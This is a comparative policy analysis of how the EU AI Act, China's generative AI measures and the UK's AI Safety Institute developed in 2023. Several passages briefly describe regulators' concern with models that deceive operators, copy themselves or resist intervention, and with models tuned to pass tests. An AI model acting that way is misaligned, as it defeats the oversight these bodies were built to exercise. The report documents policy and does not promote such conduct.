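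Larger companies had been making the same case for weeks. On 29 September a group of 15 trade associations, led by the technology lobby CCIA Europe, published a *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023). CCIA Europe summarised their request as rules on high-risk applications and "not on the underlying technology as such". The three governments used nearly the same phrase seven weeks later. The Commission had built the whole 2021 proposal on the same principle, and anyone defending it would use similar words, so the resemblance does not prove copying.

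The governments' objection to two tiers is also odd if they only wanted to protect their start-ups. Kohn and van Neerven expected the stricter tier to fall mainly on non-European companies, which would have given Mistral and Aleph Alpha a relative advantage. Perhaps the two firms hoped to build models large enough for the stricter tier, or disliked the lower tier just as much. Lobbying remains a plausible explanation because the timing fits and the companies had a clear motive. But a government that anticipated its companies' wishes without being asked would have behaved in much the same way, and Lindblom described this kind of business influence.

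### The case for binding rules

Parliament's negotiators would accept a code if the Act also contained basic duties, such as giving technical information to the companies that built on a model, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. For models with systemic risk, they wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental impact. Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, had said on 15 November that leaving the matter to later decisions might unblock the talks but "is not the desired scenario".

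Bareis argued that if the law binds only the final user of a model, the cost of compliance and the liability pass from a few rich developers to thousands of small companies and public agencies. A fault in the model also spreads to every product that contains it. This is a weakness in the three governments' position, because a hospital that buys an AI tool can control how its staff use it but cannot inspect the training data or repair the model.

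He also asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement, and pointed out that technology companies had used voluntary ethics codes for years to avoid legislation. He exaggerated when he wrote that the proposal had no external check, since the governments had suggested a body that could inspect model cards, but that body could not have imposed penalties until much later. AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that dropping foundation models would be a "historic failure", and Amnesty International accused the three countries of giving in to the industry.

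The underlying disagreement was about timing. The three governments had a fair point about untested norms, because Spain conceded in its note that nobody could yet measure the capabilities it wanted to regulate. Parliament in effect answered that developers should start testing under a legal duty and let the methods improve. The choice between these positions depends largely on how bad a failure could be during the observation period. The three governments treated such a failure as correctable by a later sanction, which is sensible for an incomplete model card but much less so for a catastrophe.

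### Three drafts in seven weeks

On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept two tiers but weakened the duties, and that replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". At a technical meeting on 27 November, the Spanish presidency told Parliament that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. A note from the Council of the EU, dated 28 November, described the resulting draft as containing "only very limited obligations". The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) shows that the text had changed again by 6 December, the day the last trilogue began.

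| Provision | Spanish plan, 17 October | Council draft, 28 November | Commission draft, 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the upper tier | "Very capable" models, judged by training computation, with no figure yet | More than 10^26 FLOP, or at least 10,000 business users in the EU | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Standard model evaluation | All models | All models | Upper tier only |
| Adversarial testing (red-teaming) | Upper tier, by vetted outsiders | Not among the upper-tier duties | Upper tier, with no requirement to use outsiders |
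| Systemic risks to assess | Risks of very capable models, before release | Risks from sale or use | Risks from development, sale or use |
| Energy consumption | No duty | Governments asked whether codes of practice could cover it | Upper tier must report it |
| Changes to the threshold | By implementing act | By implementing act | By delegated act |

The last row matters because implementing acts give member states more say over the Commission's later decisions, which is why the presidency preferred them, while delegated acts give Parliament a right to object. By 6 December, the upper-tier duties covered evaluation, testing, cybersecurity and energy use, as Parliament had asked on 27 November. Parliament had therefore recovered a good deal, but not the vetted testers and routine independent audits of October.

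The article that contains the 10^25 figure gives no reason for it. The figure is a tenth of the 10^26 proposed in November, which matched the one in President Biden's executive order a month earlier. The negotiators may have wanted the remaining test to cover more models after they dropped the separate test based on business users, which would have caught popular models however they were trained. Parliament's pressure for wider coverage would also explain the change. Both explanations are guesses based on the order of the drafts.

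### The two tiers in the final Act

Negotiators reached their deal on the night of 8–9 December, after what Gstrein and colleagues describe as an unprecedented 36-hour negotiation. Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the member states did so on 21 May.

Providers of general-purpose AI models have four main duties. They must keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, and give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence have only the last two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

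Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them by recognised methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. A model enters this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has them once its training computation passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

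The three governments got part of what they had asked for. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which was published in July 2025 and drafted with the help of nearly a thousand stakeholders. Providers that do not follow the code must satisfy the Commission in some other way, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that break the rules. The Act still includes the second tier, which the governments had opposed, and their opposition to early sanctions only delayed the fines.

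Critics doubt that the upper tier has a sound basis. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that legislators added systemic risk late and in haste, and that the concept is mainly a placeholder for uncertainty about what the models might do. Financial regulators can learn from past systemic crises, but the systemic risks of AI are still speculative, and the Act leaves providers to work out much of what they are. Carey also notes that a chatbot built on a model with systemic risk may escape close supervision if nobody sells it for one of the listed high-risk uses. Uuk would answer that the Act is deliberately open-ended, because a code is easier to revise than a law. Both can be right, but the flexibility is useful only if the Commission has enough staff and is willing to challenge what providers tell it.

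### Von der Leyen and the extinction statement

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave the EU's most prominent endorsement of the warnings of catastrophe in a speech on 13 September 2023 (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She reminded Parliament of the May statement on the need to "mitigate the risk of extinction from AI" (ANSA, 2023). She proposed a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, modelled on the UN's climate panel.

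Mangin reported in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* that, in the same speech, von der Leyen called the AI Act the world's first comprehensive "pro-innovation" AI law and wanted negotiators to adopt it as soon as possible. She did not ask for the Act to change, and her warning about extinction was a separate part of her argument.

Five weeks later the Spanish presidency wrote of "risk to life", and the draft of 6 December went much further. Its recital on systemic risk lists unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", lower barriers to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models. No earlier draft had described loss of human control. The recital also lists discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy, which had been European concerns since 2021.

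Von der Leyen could have influenced the wording, since the dates are compatible and she led the institution that wrote the December draft, but nothing in the wording suggests that she did. The recital attributes the list to "international approaches", and much of it follows the G7's code of conduct of October 2023. None of the definitions of systemic risk mentions extinction. It seems more likely that the speech and the recital both drew on an international discussion that had changed over the summer. A recital creates no duty by itself, but it helps to explain which systemic risks a provider has to assess, so the passage brought loss of control into European law, which a speech could not do.

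The main definition in the December draft was still a market regulator's. It required a systemic risk to have "a significant impact on the internal market" because of the model's reach, so the Act treated even a danger to public safety partly as a disturbance to trade between member states.

### Was the law obsolete when ChatGPT arrived?

According to Uuk, the gap in the AI Act was already known before ChatGPT "made it politically impossible to ignore". He calls the story that ChatGPT exposed an obsolete law tidy but incomplete. Versions of that story appear in Gstrein and colleagues, who write that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators, and in Carey, who thinks the new chatbots nearly derailed the Act.

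Uuk has a stake in the answer. He heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, and according to his own biography he helped shape the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Gstrein and colleagues cite a paper he co-wrote during the trilogues, which recommended treating foundation models and generative AI as kinds of general-purpose AI. The final Act uses general-purpose AI as its single category, which is compatible with successful lobbying, though the Council had been using the term since 2021.

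The drafts confirm his dates. By the time ChatGPT appeared, the Council had exempted general-purpose AI, brought it back in and agreed on duties for its providers. Even if OpenAI had released nothing that winter, the Act would probably still have contained rules for general-purpose systems.

They would have been different rules, though. The gap that people noticed in 2021 was that the maker of a general-purpose system might escape duties that would then fall on its customers. Under the Council's solution, a provider still had obligations only if someone might put its system to a high-risk use. No draft before 2023 required a developer to test a model because its general abilities might be dangerous. The Spanish plan introduced that idea, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and a summer of public warnings.

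Uuk's account explains why the EU could act quickly, but it understates the difficulties between 2021 and 2023. The rival account goes too far in calling the law obsolete, because negotiators did not have to rebuild it. They kept its four levels of risk for particular uses and added a separate set of rules for models.

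## China's interim measures for generative AI

On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is responsible for online content, and two ministries signed a regulation on synthetic media, covering AI-generated text, images and video. By April 2023 the CAC had published a draft of another regulation for almost the same products. The final version, in July 2023, required much less of companies than the draft.

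### The registry and the labels

The CAC began regulating AI as an extension of its internet work. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) attributes the agency's first two AI regulations to the party's worries about how people create and spread content online. One of those worries was the news app Toutiao, whose algorithm picked stories for each reader and so weakened the party's control over what people read.

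The CAC and three other bodies signed a regulation on recommendation algorithms on 31 December 2021. It required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and adjust their lists of hot topics by hand to suit official priorities. In 2020 a magazine article had described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders into dangerous schedules, and after the public outcry regulators also added protections for workers. The regulation also gave users the right to switch recommendations off.

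The same regulation created the algorithm registry. Developers had to register any recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, disclose which data they had trained it on, and assess its security themselves. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) cites a report that, in the first meetings about these filings, CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail that company staff resorted to metaphors. The officials were learning, however, and they could use the registry again.

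China's regulation of November 2022 covered "deep synthesis", a term that the technology company Tencent had promoted as a blander name for deepfakes. Providers had to put a digital watermark in everything they generated and add a visible label where the content might mislead people. Some also had to carry out security assessments and file with the algorithm registry.

The July 2023 text requires registration, security assessment and labelling, mostly by reference to other rules. Article 17 requires providers to register their algorithms under the recommendation rules, and Article 12 requires them to label images and video under the deep synthesis rules.

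The CAC still wanted a new regulation because, as Sheehan explains, the deep synthesis rules were mainly a response to fake pictures and voices. Labels do little to address the problems with text from a large language model, and the rules did not cover services that run offline. They also did not address how general-purpose the technology had become, a problem the EU also had with its purpose-based AI Act.

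### From the April draft to the July text

The CAC published its draft for comment on 11 April 2023. The final version is dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August. Both are available in English, the draft as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and the final version as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

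| Provision | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public. Organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
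| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, depending on the type of service |
| User identity | Users must give their real identity, as the Cybersecurity Law provides | Providers must sign service agreements with registered users |
| Security assessment and registration | Every service offered to the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
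| Output that breaks the rules | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop and remove it, correct the model, and report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining |
| Penalties | Those in existing laws. Where there are none, suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Those in existing laws. Where there are none, warnings and suspension, with no fine |
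| Development | One article supporting home-grown innovation and international cooperation | Equal weight for development and security, and support for new applications, chips, shared computing power and public training data |

Developers could hardly have met the draft's standard of accuracy. Language models sometimes write fluent falsehoods, and their training data comes from millions of unchecked websites. Under the April wording, a single invented quotation would have put a provider in breach. In *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng describe the July revision as a move from judging results to judging conduct. A provider can comply with the July version by showing that it made a serious effort.

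The change in scope may be smaller than it looks in English. In DigiChina's translation, the draft applied to research and development and to public services, which suggests that either was enough by itself. The Chinese original puts both in one clause, which can also mean development for the purpose of serving the public. On that reading, the CAC never intended to regulate a laboratory's private experiments, and the July exemption removed an ambiguity. Even so, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) write in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, that the exemption greatly reduced the burden on developers and reassured businesses that wanted to use generative AI internally.

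Removing the identity clause probably changed even less. The draft had only referred to a duty in the Cybersecurity Law, which remained in force, and the deep synthesis rules separately required users to register under their real names.

Article 6 of the draft required security assessment and registration for every public service. In July the CAC narrowed both duties to services that can influence public opinion, although Sun and Zeng treat them as new duties added to balance the milder penalties. The change may not have helped popular chatbots much, since a product that answers questions from millions of people can plainly influence opinion. By early September, eleven companies had completed filings and received approval to offer their services to the public.

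The fines, at most about $14,500, were in any case too small to worry a large company. Businesses gained more from the less noticed removal of the draft's ban on building profiles of users from what they typed.

Other changes made the rules stricter. Providers now had to report illegal content to the authorities, and the CAC could arrange for foreign services that broke Chinese rules to be blocked. Sun and Zeng connect this with the sale of ChatGPT accounts on the shopping site Taobao soon after the chatbot's release.

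### Who asked for the changes

Singer and Sheehan give much of the credit to Chinese scholars, who held roundtables and published articles proposing specific amendments, many of which they say the final version reflected. This is the best supported of the claims about influence because the proposals were public and anyone can compare them with the July text, although Singer and Sheehan do not match proposals to clauses. One prominent scholar, Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, took the title of her analysis from a phrase common in party circles, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

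The evidence about companies is weaker. According to Singer and Sheehan, Baidu "quietly lobbied" for similar amendments, having released an invitation-only version of its chatbot Ernie Bot a month before the draft. Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and several others among those who gave feedback, but write only that the changes "appear attributable" to that feedback. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, an earlier article by Sun and Zeng, inferred the likely content of the comments from public statements. No published submission or meeting record links a company to a clause. The case resembles the one against Mistral and Aleph Alpha in Europe, where the motive and timing are consistent with company influence but the documents to confirm it are missing.

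The third candidate is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. It is listed second, after the CAC, among the seven bodies that issued the July text. Singer and Sheehan point out that the order of signatures indicates rank in Chinese government, and they take the NDRC's place as evidence that economic planners had gained influence over AI policy.

Sun and Zeng also think the CAC had become less prominent. The number of signatories is poor evidence for that, because the CAC had also issued the drafts of both earlier regulations alone and brought in other ministries for the final versions. The NDRC's presence is better evidence, since it had signed neither of the earlier regulations. But a high place on the list shows an agency's standing, not that it wrote or deleted anything.

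Sun and Zeng report that the consultation closed on 10 May and that the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May. Thirteen days is a short time to read the comments and rewrite most of a regulation, so officials may have started revising before the deadline. The approval also came a week before the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, so that statement cannot have influenced the measures unless the other ministries reopened the text in June.

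### Technological confidence or control of information

Singer and Sheehan see the softening as part of a cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control over AI when they think the country is technologically strong and loosen it when they think it is behind. From 2017 to early 2020 they wanted to catch up, so they spent heavily and regulated little. They then became confident, as Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition and the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021. The government halted the stock-market launch of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and let the CAC write its first two AI regulations.

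ChatGPT ended that confidence at a difficult time for the government. Singer and Sheehan put growth in 2022 at 3.1 percent, youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent the following June, and people had protested against the Covid lockdowns. Singer and Sheehan argue that these pressures made the government willing to give up some control to help its companies. The government also postponed a comprehensive AI law, after the State Council announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing one. Controls began to tighten again in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones.

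The April draft is a problem for this account. By then Chinese leaders had known for months that their companies were behind, yet the CAC published the most demanding AI rules it had ever proposed. Singer and Sheehan reply that regulators at first followed their established playbook. That is believable, since an agency that exists to control content will not change its habits in a few weeks. But it means low confidence among leaders did not produce loose rules by itself. The scholars, companies and planners still had to object, which makes them more important than the cycle alone would suggest.

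A second difficulty is that the account relies on two factors, technological confidence and economic growth. Singer and Sheehan write that the two rose and fell together until 2025. If so, the earlier periods cannot show which of them mattered. But their figures do not quite fit that claim, because growth was around 6.5 percent a year in the first period, when China considered itself behind. That period suggests confidence in technology had more to do with the loose rules than growth did, though a single period is weak evidence.

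A simpler reading is that the purpose throughout was to control information. Sheehan himself had called this the overriding goal of Chinese AI regulation in 2023, ahead of addressing social problems and achieving technological leadership. Comparing the two versions of the generative AI rules can test this reading, because a government that cared mainly about controlling information should have kept its rules on political content while relaxing others.

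The April draft required output to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and banned subversion, separatism and other listed content. In July the CAC dropped a vague phrase about content that might upset the economic or social order, but it kept the values requirement and the other political bans, and added a ban on harming the nation's image. The clauses it relaxed, on factual accuracy, training data and retraining deadlines, would have cost developers a great deal and done little for censorship. The exemption for models that stay inside a laboratory also fits a focus on censorship, since these models cannot sway public opinion and a content regulator has little reason to inspect them.

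Information control therefore explains most of the rules' content. The cycle better explains why the rules became milder, though Singer and Sheehan mention one way information control might explain this too. A social media post can reach millions of people, while a chatbot answers one person at a time, so an occasional forbidden answer about Taiwan does limited damage. Officials who came to see chatbots this way could have relaxed the rules without caring any less about censorship.

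### Official and scientific statements about catastrophe

Neither motive gave the CAC much reason to consider catastrophic risk, and the interim measures do not mention it. Providers have no duty to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon or whether people could lose control of it. The April draft came closest to addressing such risks by requiring providers to cut off users who wrote malicious software, but the final version refers only to illegal activities in general. Because of the exemption, a company could also train and use a very capable model internally without any duty under these rules.

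On 28 April 2023, during the consultation, the Politburo, the party's senior decision-making body, called for attention to developing general AI, creating an environment that encourages innovation, and preventing risks. The statement is better evidence of the official wish to catch up than of concern about AGI. Foreign readers sometimes treat it as an early acknowledgement of dangers from AGI, and it could be, but the Chinese term can mean either AGI or AI with general uses, the statement did not specify which risks it meant, and it came from a meeting about the economy. It may also have helped the scholars and companies who were then criticising the draft.

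In October President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles addressed to other countries. One principle is that AI should always remain under human control. Sheehan lists a set of ethical norms from September 2021, written by an expert committee connected to the science ministry, that already said humans should keep control of AI. Such a principle can refer to a system that people can no longer correct, or just to a company that must answer for what its software does. The Initiative also objected to countries that obstruct others' development of AI, which was a complaint about American export controls.

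Two weeks later, at the British summit at Bletchley Park, China signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. This was the Chinese government's clearest endorsement of that idea in 2023. However, 28 countries and the EU had agreed the text jointly, and signing it placed no duties on Chinese developers.

Scientists spoke more plainly. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University signed the extinction statement in May. In October Zhang, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of public policy, joined Hinton, Bengio and others in a paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Sheehan had already named Xue as a notable contributor to China's debate on AI rules, so at least one of these people had some standing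 with policymakers. Singer and Sheehan write that a growing number of senior experts close to the government voiced such concerns in this period, but they judge that progress was slow and mostly confined to scientists.

### The technical standard

One official document eventually turned these concerns into an instruction to companies. The interim measures leave the details of security assessment to technical standards, which for cybersecurity are written by a committee called TC260. The committee circulated a draft of the document in October 2023 and released the final version on 29 February 2024.

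The February version, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), adds a sentence to the general provisions. Providers are to watch for long-term risks and to be careful with AI that might be able to deceive people, copy itself or alter itself. They should also focus on the danger that people will use generative AI to write malware or to make biological or chemical weapons. The general provisions of the October version, in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), do not mention deception or self-replication.

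The sentence appeared less than five months after the Initiative and the Bletchley summit, which may have prompted it. The list of drafters suggests that it may also have had domestic origins. TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) names Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory among the organisations involved, and Zhang Linghan among the individuals. It also lists Baidu, SenseTime and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei. The companies' participation is firmer evidence of industry access than anything known about the July regulation, but the list does not show who proposed the sentence.

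The sentence about deception and weapons also had little practical force. Under the October draft, a provider's assessment had to cover every provision. In the February version it has to cover only chapters 5 to 8, and the sentence is in chapter 4. A provider could therefore pass the assessment without doing anything about it.

Providers must test for 31 security risks listed in an appendix to the standard, starting with content that violates socialist values. None of the risks concerns deception by a model, self-replication or weapons. Providers need at least 2,000 test questions and a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, including at least 200 for each risk under socialist values and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* concludes that political censorship is the standard's "bottom line".

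TC260 also tried to stop models from refusing too much. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 questions that it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 percent of another 300 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, culture and history. Human reviewers also put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be free of the listed risks.

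A model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass TC260's tests. That allowance is reasonable for rude or politically awkward replies to a single user, where a stricter limit might make the product useless. It would make no sense for instructions that could help someone build a biological weapon, because one accurate answer may be enough. TC260 had designed its tests for the first kind of problem. The Chinese word in the title, *anquan*, means both safety and security, and, as Singer and Sheehan note, "AI safety" in China had until then largely meant the control of content.

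In May 2024 the authorities published a draft that would turn the technical document into a national standard. ChinaTalk reports that the draft left out the document's warning about long-term risks.

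## The United Kingdom turns to frontier risk

In March 2023 the British government thought it too early to regulate foundation models. By early November it had set up a public body to test them and had persuaded 27 other countries and the EU to sign a declaration about the harm they might do. Rishi Sunak was prime minister throughout, with the same party in power and the same Parliament, so a change of government cannot explain the change of policy.

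### The white paper

The UK government set out its plans on 29 March in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Existing regulators would apply five principles, including fairness and accountability, to AI in their own fields. The principles would have no legal force, and the government would not create a new regulator. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote that Britain was free to choose this approach because it had left the EU, and that rushing to legislate would risk "placing undue burdens on businesses".

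Donelan recognised that a foundation model's risks vary greatly with its use, and she wanted regulation to depend on that use, as the European Commission had in 2021. In a passage that Ritchie and colleagues quote, the government called specific regulatory action on foundation models "premature" because it might stifle innovation and discourage adoption. Computer Weekly reported that regulators could still issue guidance on large language models.

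By then ChatGPT had been public for four months, GPT-4 for two weeks and the pause letter for one week. A white paper takes months to prepare, so officials may have had little chance to react to GPT-4. But they had certainly seen ChatGPT and were still not convinced that general-purpose models needed rules of their own.

### From national capability to safety research

The AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government, had warned ministers about foundation models in a memo in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), the council's follow-up note the next April, describes the memo. The council was mainly worried that Britain would fall behind. Only a few large companies could afford to train these models, and without national capability the country risked a technology gap that would become harder to close. The council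 listed bias, false information, lost privacy, monopoly and unemployment as harms, but did not mention catastrophe. It also asked for a "proving ground" where people could rigorously test the models before using them, so public testing had been proposed before ministers connected it with extreme risks.

The government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March and gave it £100 million on 24 April. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would spend it on infrastructure for foundation models and buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Donelan called safety and reliability the greatest capability the country could develop, but her reason was that businesses and the public would not adopt AI they did not trust.

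The government's description of this body changed four times in just over six months.

| Date in 2023 | Name | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Foundation Model Taskforce | "Sovereign" national capability and broad adoption of safe and reliable models |
| 12 June | Foundation Model Taskforce | AI safety research, with early access to leading companies' models |
| 18 June | Foundation Model Taskforce, with a new chair | Safety research before a global summit, while still seizing AI's opportunities |
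| 7 September | Frontier AI Taskforce | A research team in government that can evaluate risk from the most capable models |
| November | AI Safety Institute | To "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI |

The biggest change came between the first two dates. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on 12 June, Sunak cited the taskforce's £100 million as proof that Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". Ministers had set aside this money seven weeks earlier for infrastructure and procurement, and Sunak did not mention that its purpose had changed.

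The new chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the pause letter. Ritchie and colleagues quote an article in which he wrote of the race to build AGI, "We are not powerless to slow down this race." The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* records that Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

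Hogarth reported in the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the taskforce's first progress report, that in June the technology department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had interrupted his doctorate to join in April. Eleven weeks later the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of such experience between them. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio; Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended; and the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its partners included ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, and the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement.

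### The May meeting

On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* reports that this was the first time Sunak had publicly acknowledged an existential threat from AI.

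TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of the meeting. After some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that he asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit in November, and each agreed to let the government test models before release.

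The declaration matches the extinction statement, which was published six days after the meeting. The three men may already have signed it, since organisers collect signatures before they publish, or the sources may have merged two conversations. The official statement at least confirms that existential threats were discussed. It does not mention a summit or early access to models, both of which Sunak announced within three weeks.

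It is also unclear who suggested the summit. According to TIME, Britain was already planning it and Sunak issued the invitations. Ritchie and colleagues, citing a 2024 article, write that the company heads argued that Britain could lead such a summit. Both accounts could be true if officials had a loose plan that the company heads encouraged. The answer affects how much credit the companies deserve, but no published minutes settle it.

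### Bletchley Park and China's invitation

Sunak announced the summit in early June during a visit to Washington, where he was asked whether Britain was too small to be the centre of AI regulation. According to NCC Group's *UK pitched as hub for AI regulation* (2023), the government at that stage spoke of bringing together "like-minded" countries, a phrase that would normally exclude China.

The government invited China to the event. Ritchie and colleagues report that Conservative members of Parliament who favoured a harder line on Beijing objected, but Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean far less without Chinese support. Nobody in the government was sure that China would accept. Sunak's willingness to face opposition within his own party suggests he wanted more from the event than good publicity.

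Two weeks beforehand, Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported that Sunak was also pressing other governments to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm". He used stronger language himself in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, though he called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. He repeated the substance of the extinction statement and warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, as LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023) reported. He also told the public that there was no cause for alarm yet.

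The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised particular risks from frontier AI, including in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the need to cooperate on safety. They also commissioned a report on the state of the science, to be chaired by Bengio, and South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. Some governments and companies agreed to work together on testing models. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, called the progress limited but meaningful and noted that there was little detail about early access to models.

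Before the summit, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, had doubted whether Sunak had the stature to bring so many leaders together. Afterwards, Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that the results were narrow but near the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. He also thought British influence over AI might already have peaked, because most leading companies were American and China had far more economic weight.

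### What the institute could test

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in the same week, and the United States announced a counterpart. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four subjects for early tests: help with harmful acts such as cybercrime or making weapons; harm to society, including bias and manipulation; how well a model's safeguards worked; and loss of control. For loss of control, testers would look at whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene.

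The government gave two reasons for evaluating models itself. First, most evaluations of the best models took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Second, only a government could test for some threats to national security, because the testers needed secret knowledge to judge the answers. But the institute was "not a regulator", and it would not certify any model as safe or take responsibility for any decision to release one.

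Access was harder to arrange than Sunak had suggested. In June he announced "early or priority access", and Hogarth's September report used the stronger phrase "deep model access". TIME found that officials and the companies had agreed on the June wording without deciding what it meant technically. Officials first asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Having them would have allowed closer study than typing questions. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, partly because other governments might then demand the same. Officials dropped the request after concluding that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

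A second problem was that if testers used a company's own computers, its staff could watch and perhaps adjust the model to pass. The two sides agreed that companies would keep no logs of the tests. They also agreed that testers would not type in classified information, so testers asked about harmless substitutes. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

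By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public launch. One was Google's Gemini Ultra. Two of TIME's sources said the testers found no significant, previously unknown risks in it. Irving admitted that the science was too weak to rule out every danger. The institute often kept its results private, so outsiders could not tell whether companies had changed anything in response.

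In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth insisted the focus had been on security from the start. But Fortune (2025) pointed out that Sunak had also asked the institute to study social harms, and the founding document confirms this.

### What changed Sunak's mind

Personal access to Sunak is the explanation that best fits the timing of the government's shift towards safety. Its April announcement treated safety mainly as a condition for adoption. At Downing Street on 24 May, Sunak discussed existential threats with the heads of three companies. Two days later he met the head of Google's parent company, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023). By 12 June he had redirected the taskforce's money to safety research. The New Statesman (2026) reports that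 Hassabis also briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat.

But if TIME is right that Sunak raised the dangers himself, he was already concerned before the meeting. Newspapers had been covering the pause letter and Hinton's resignation for weeks. The company heads may have mattered more for the access they could give him to unreleased models than for what they told him, because a government cannot test those models unless their developers cooperate.

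Others have looked to Sunak's advisers to explain his change of direction. In 2023 Politico connected it with Silicon Valley and with effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the best ways to help others and in some cases regard AI catastrophe as a leading concern. A polemical article in spiked, *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), cites a claim that about $500 million from effective altruists helped bring about politicians' interest in the subject. That sum shows that the movement had money, but not that the money changed any decision in London.

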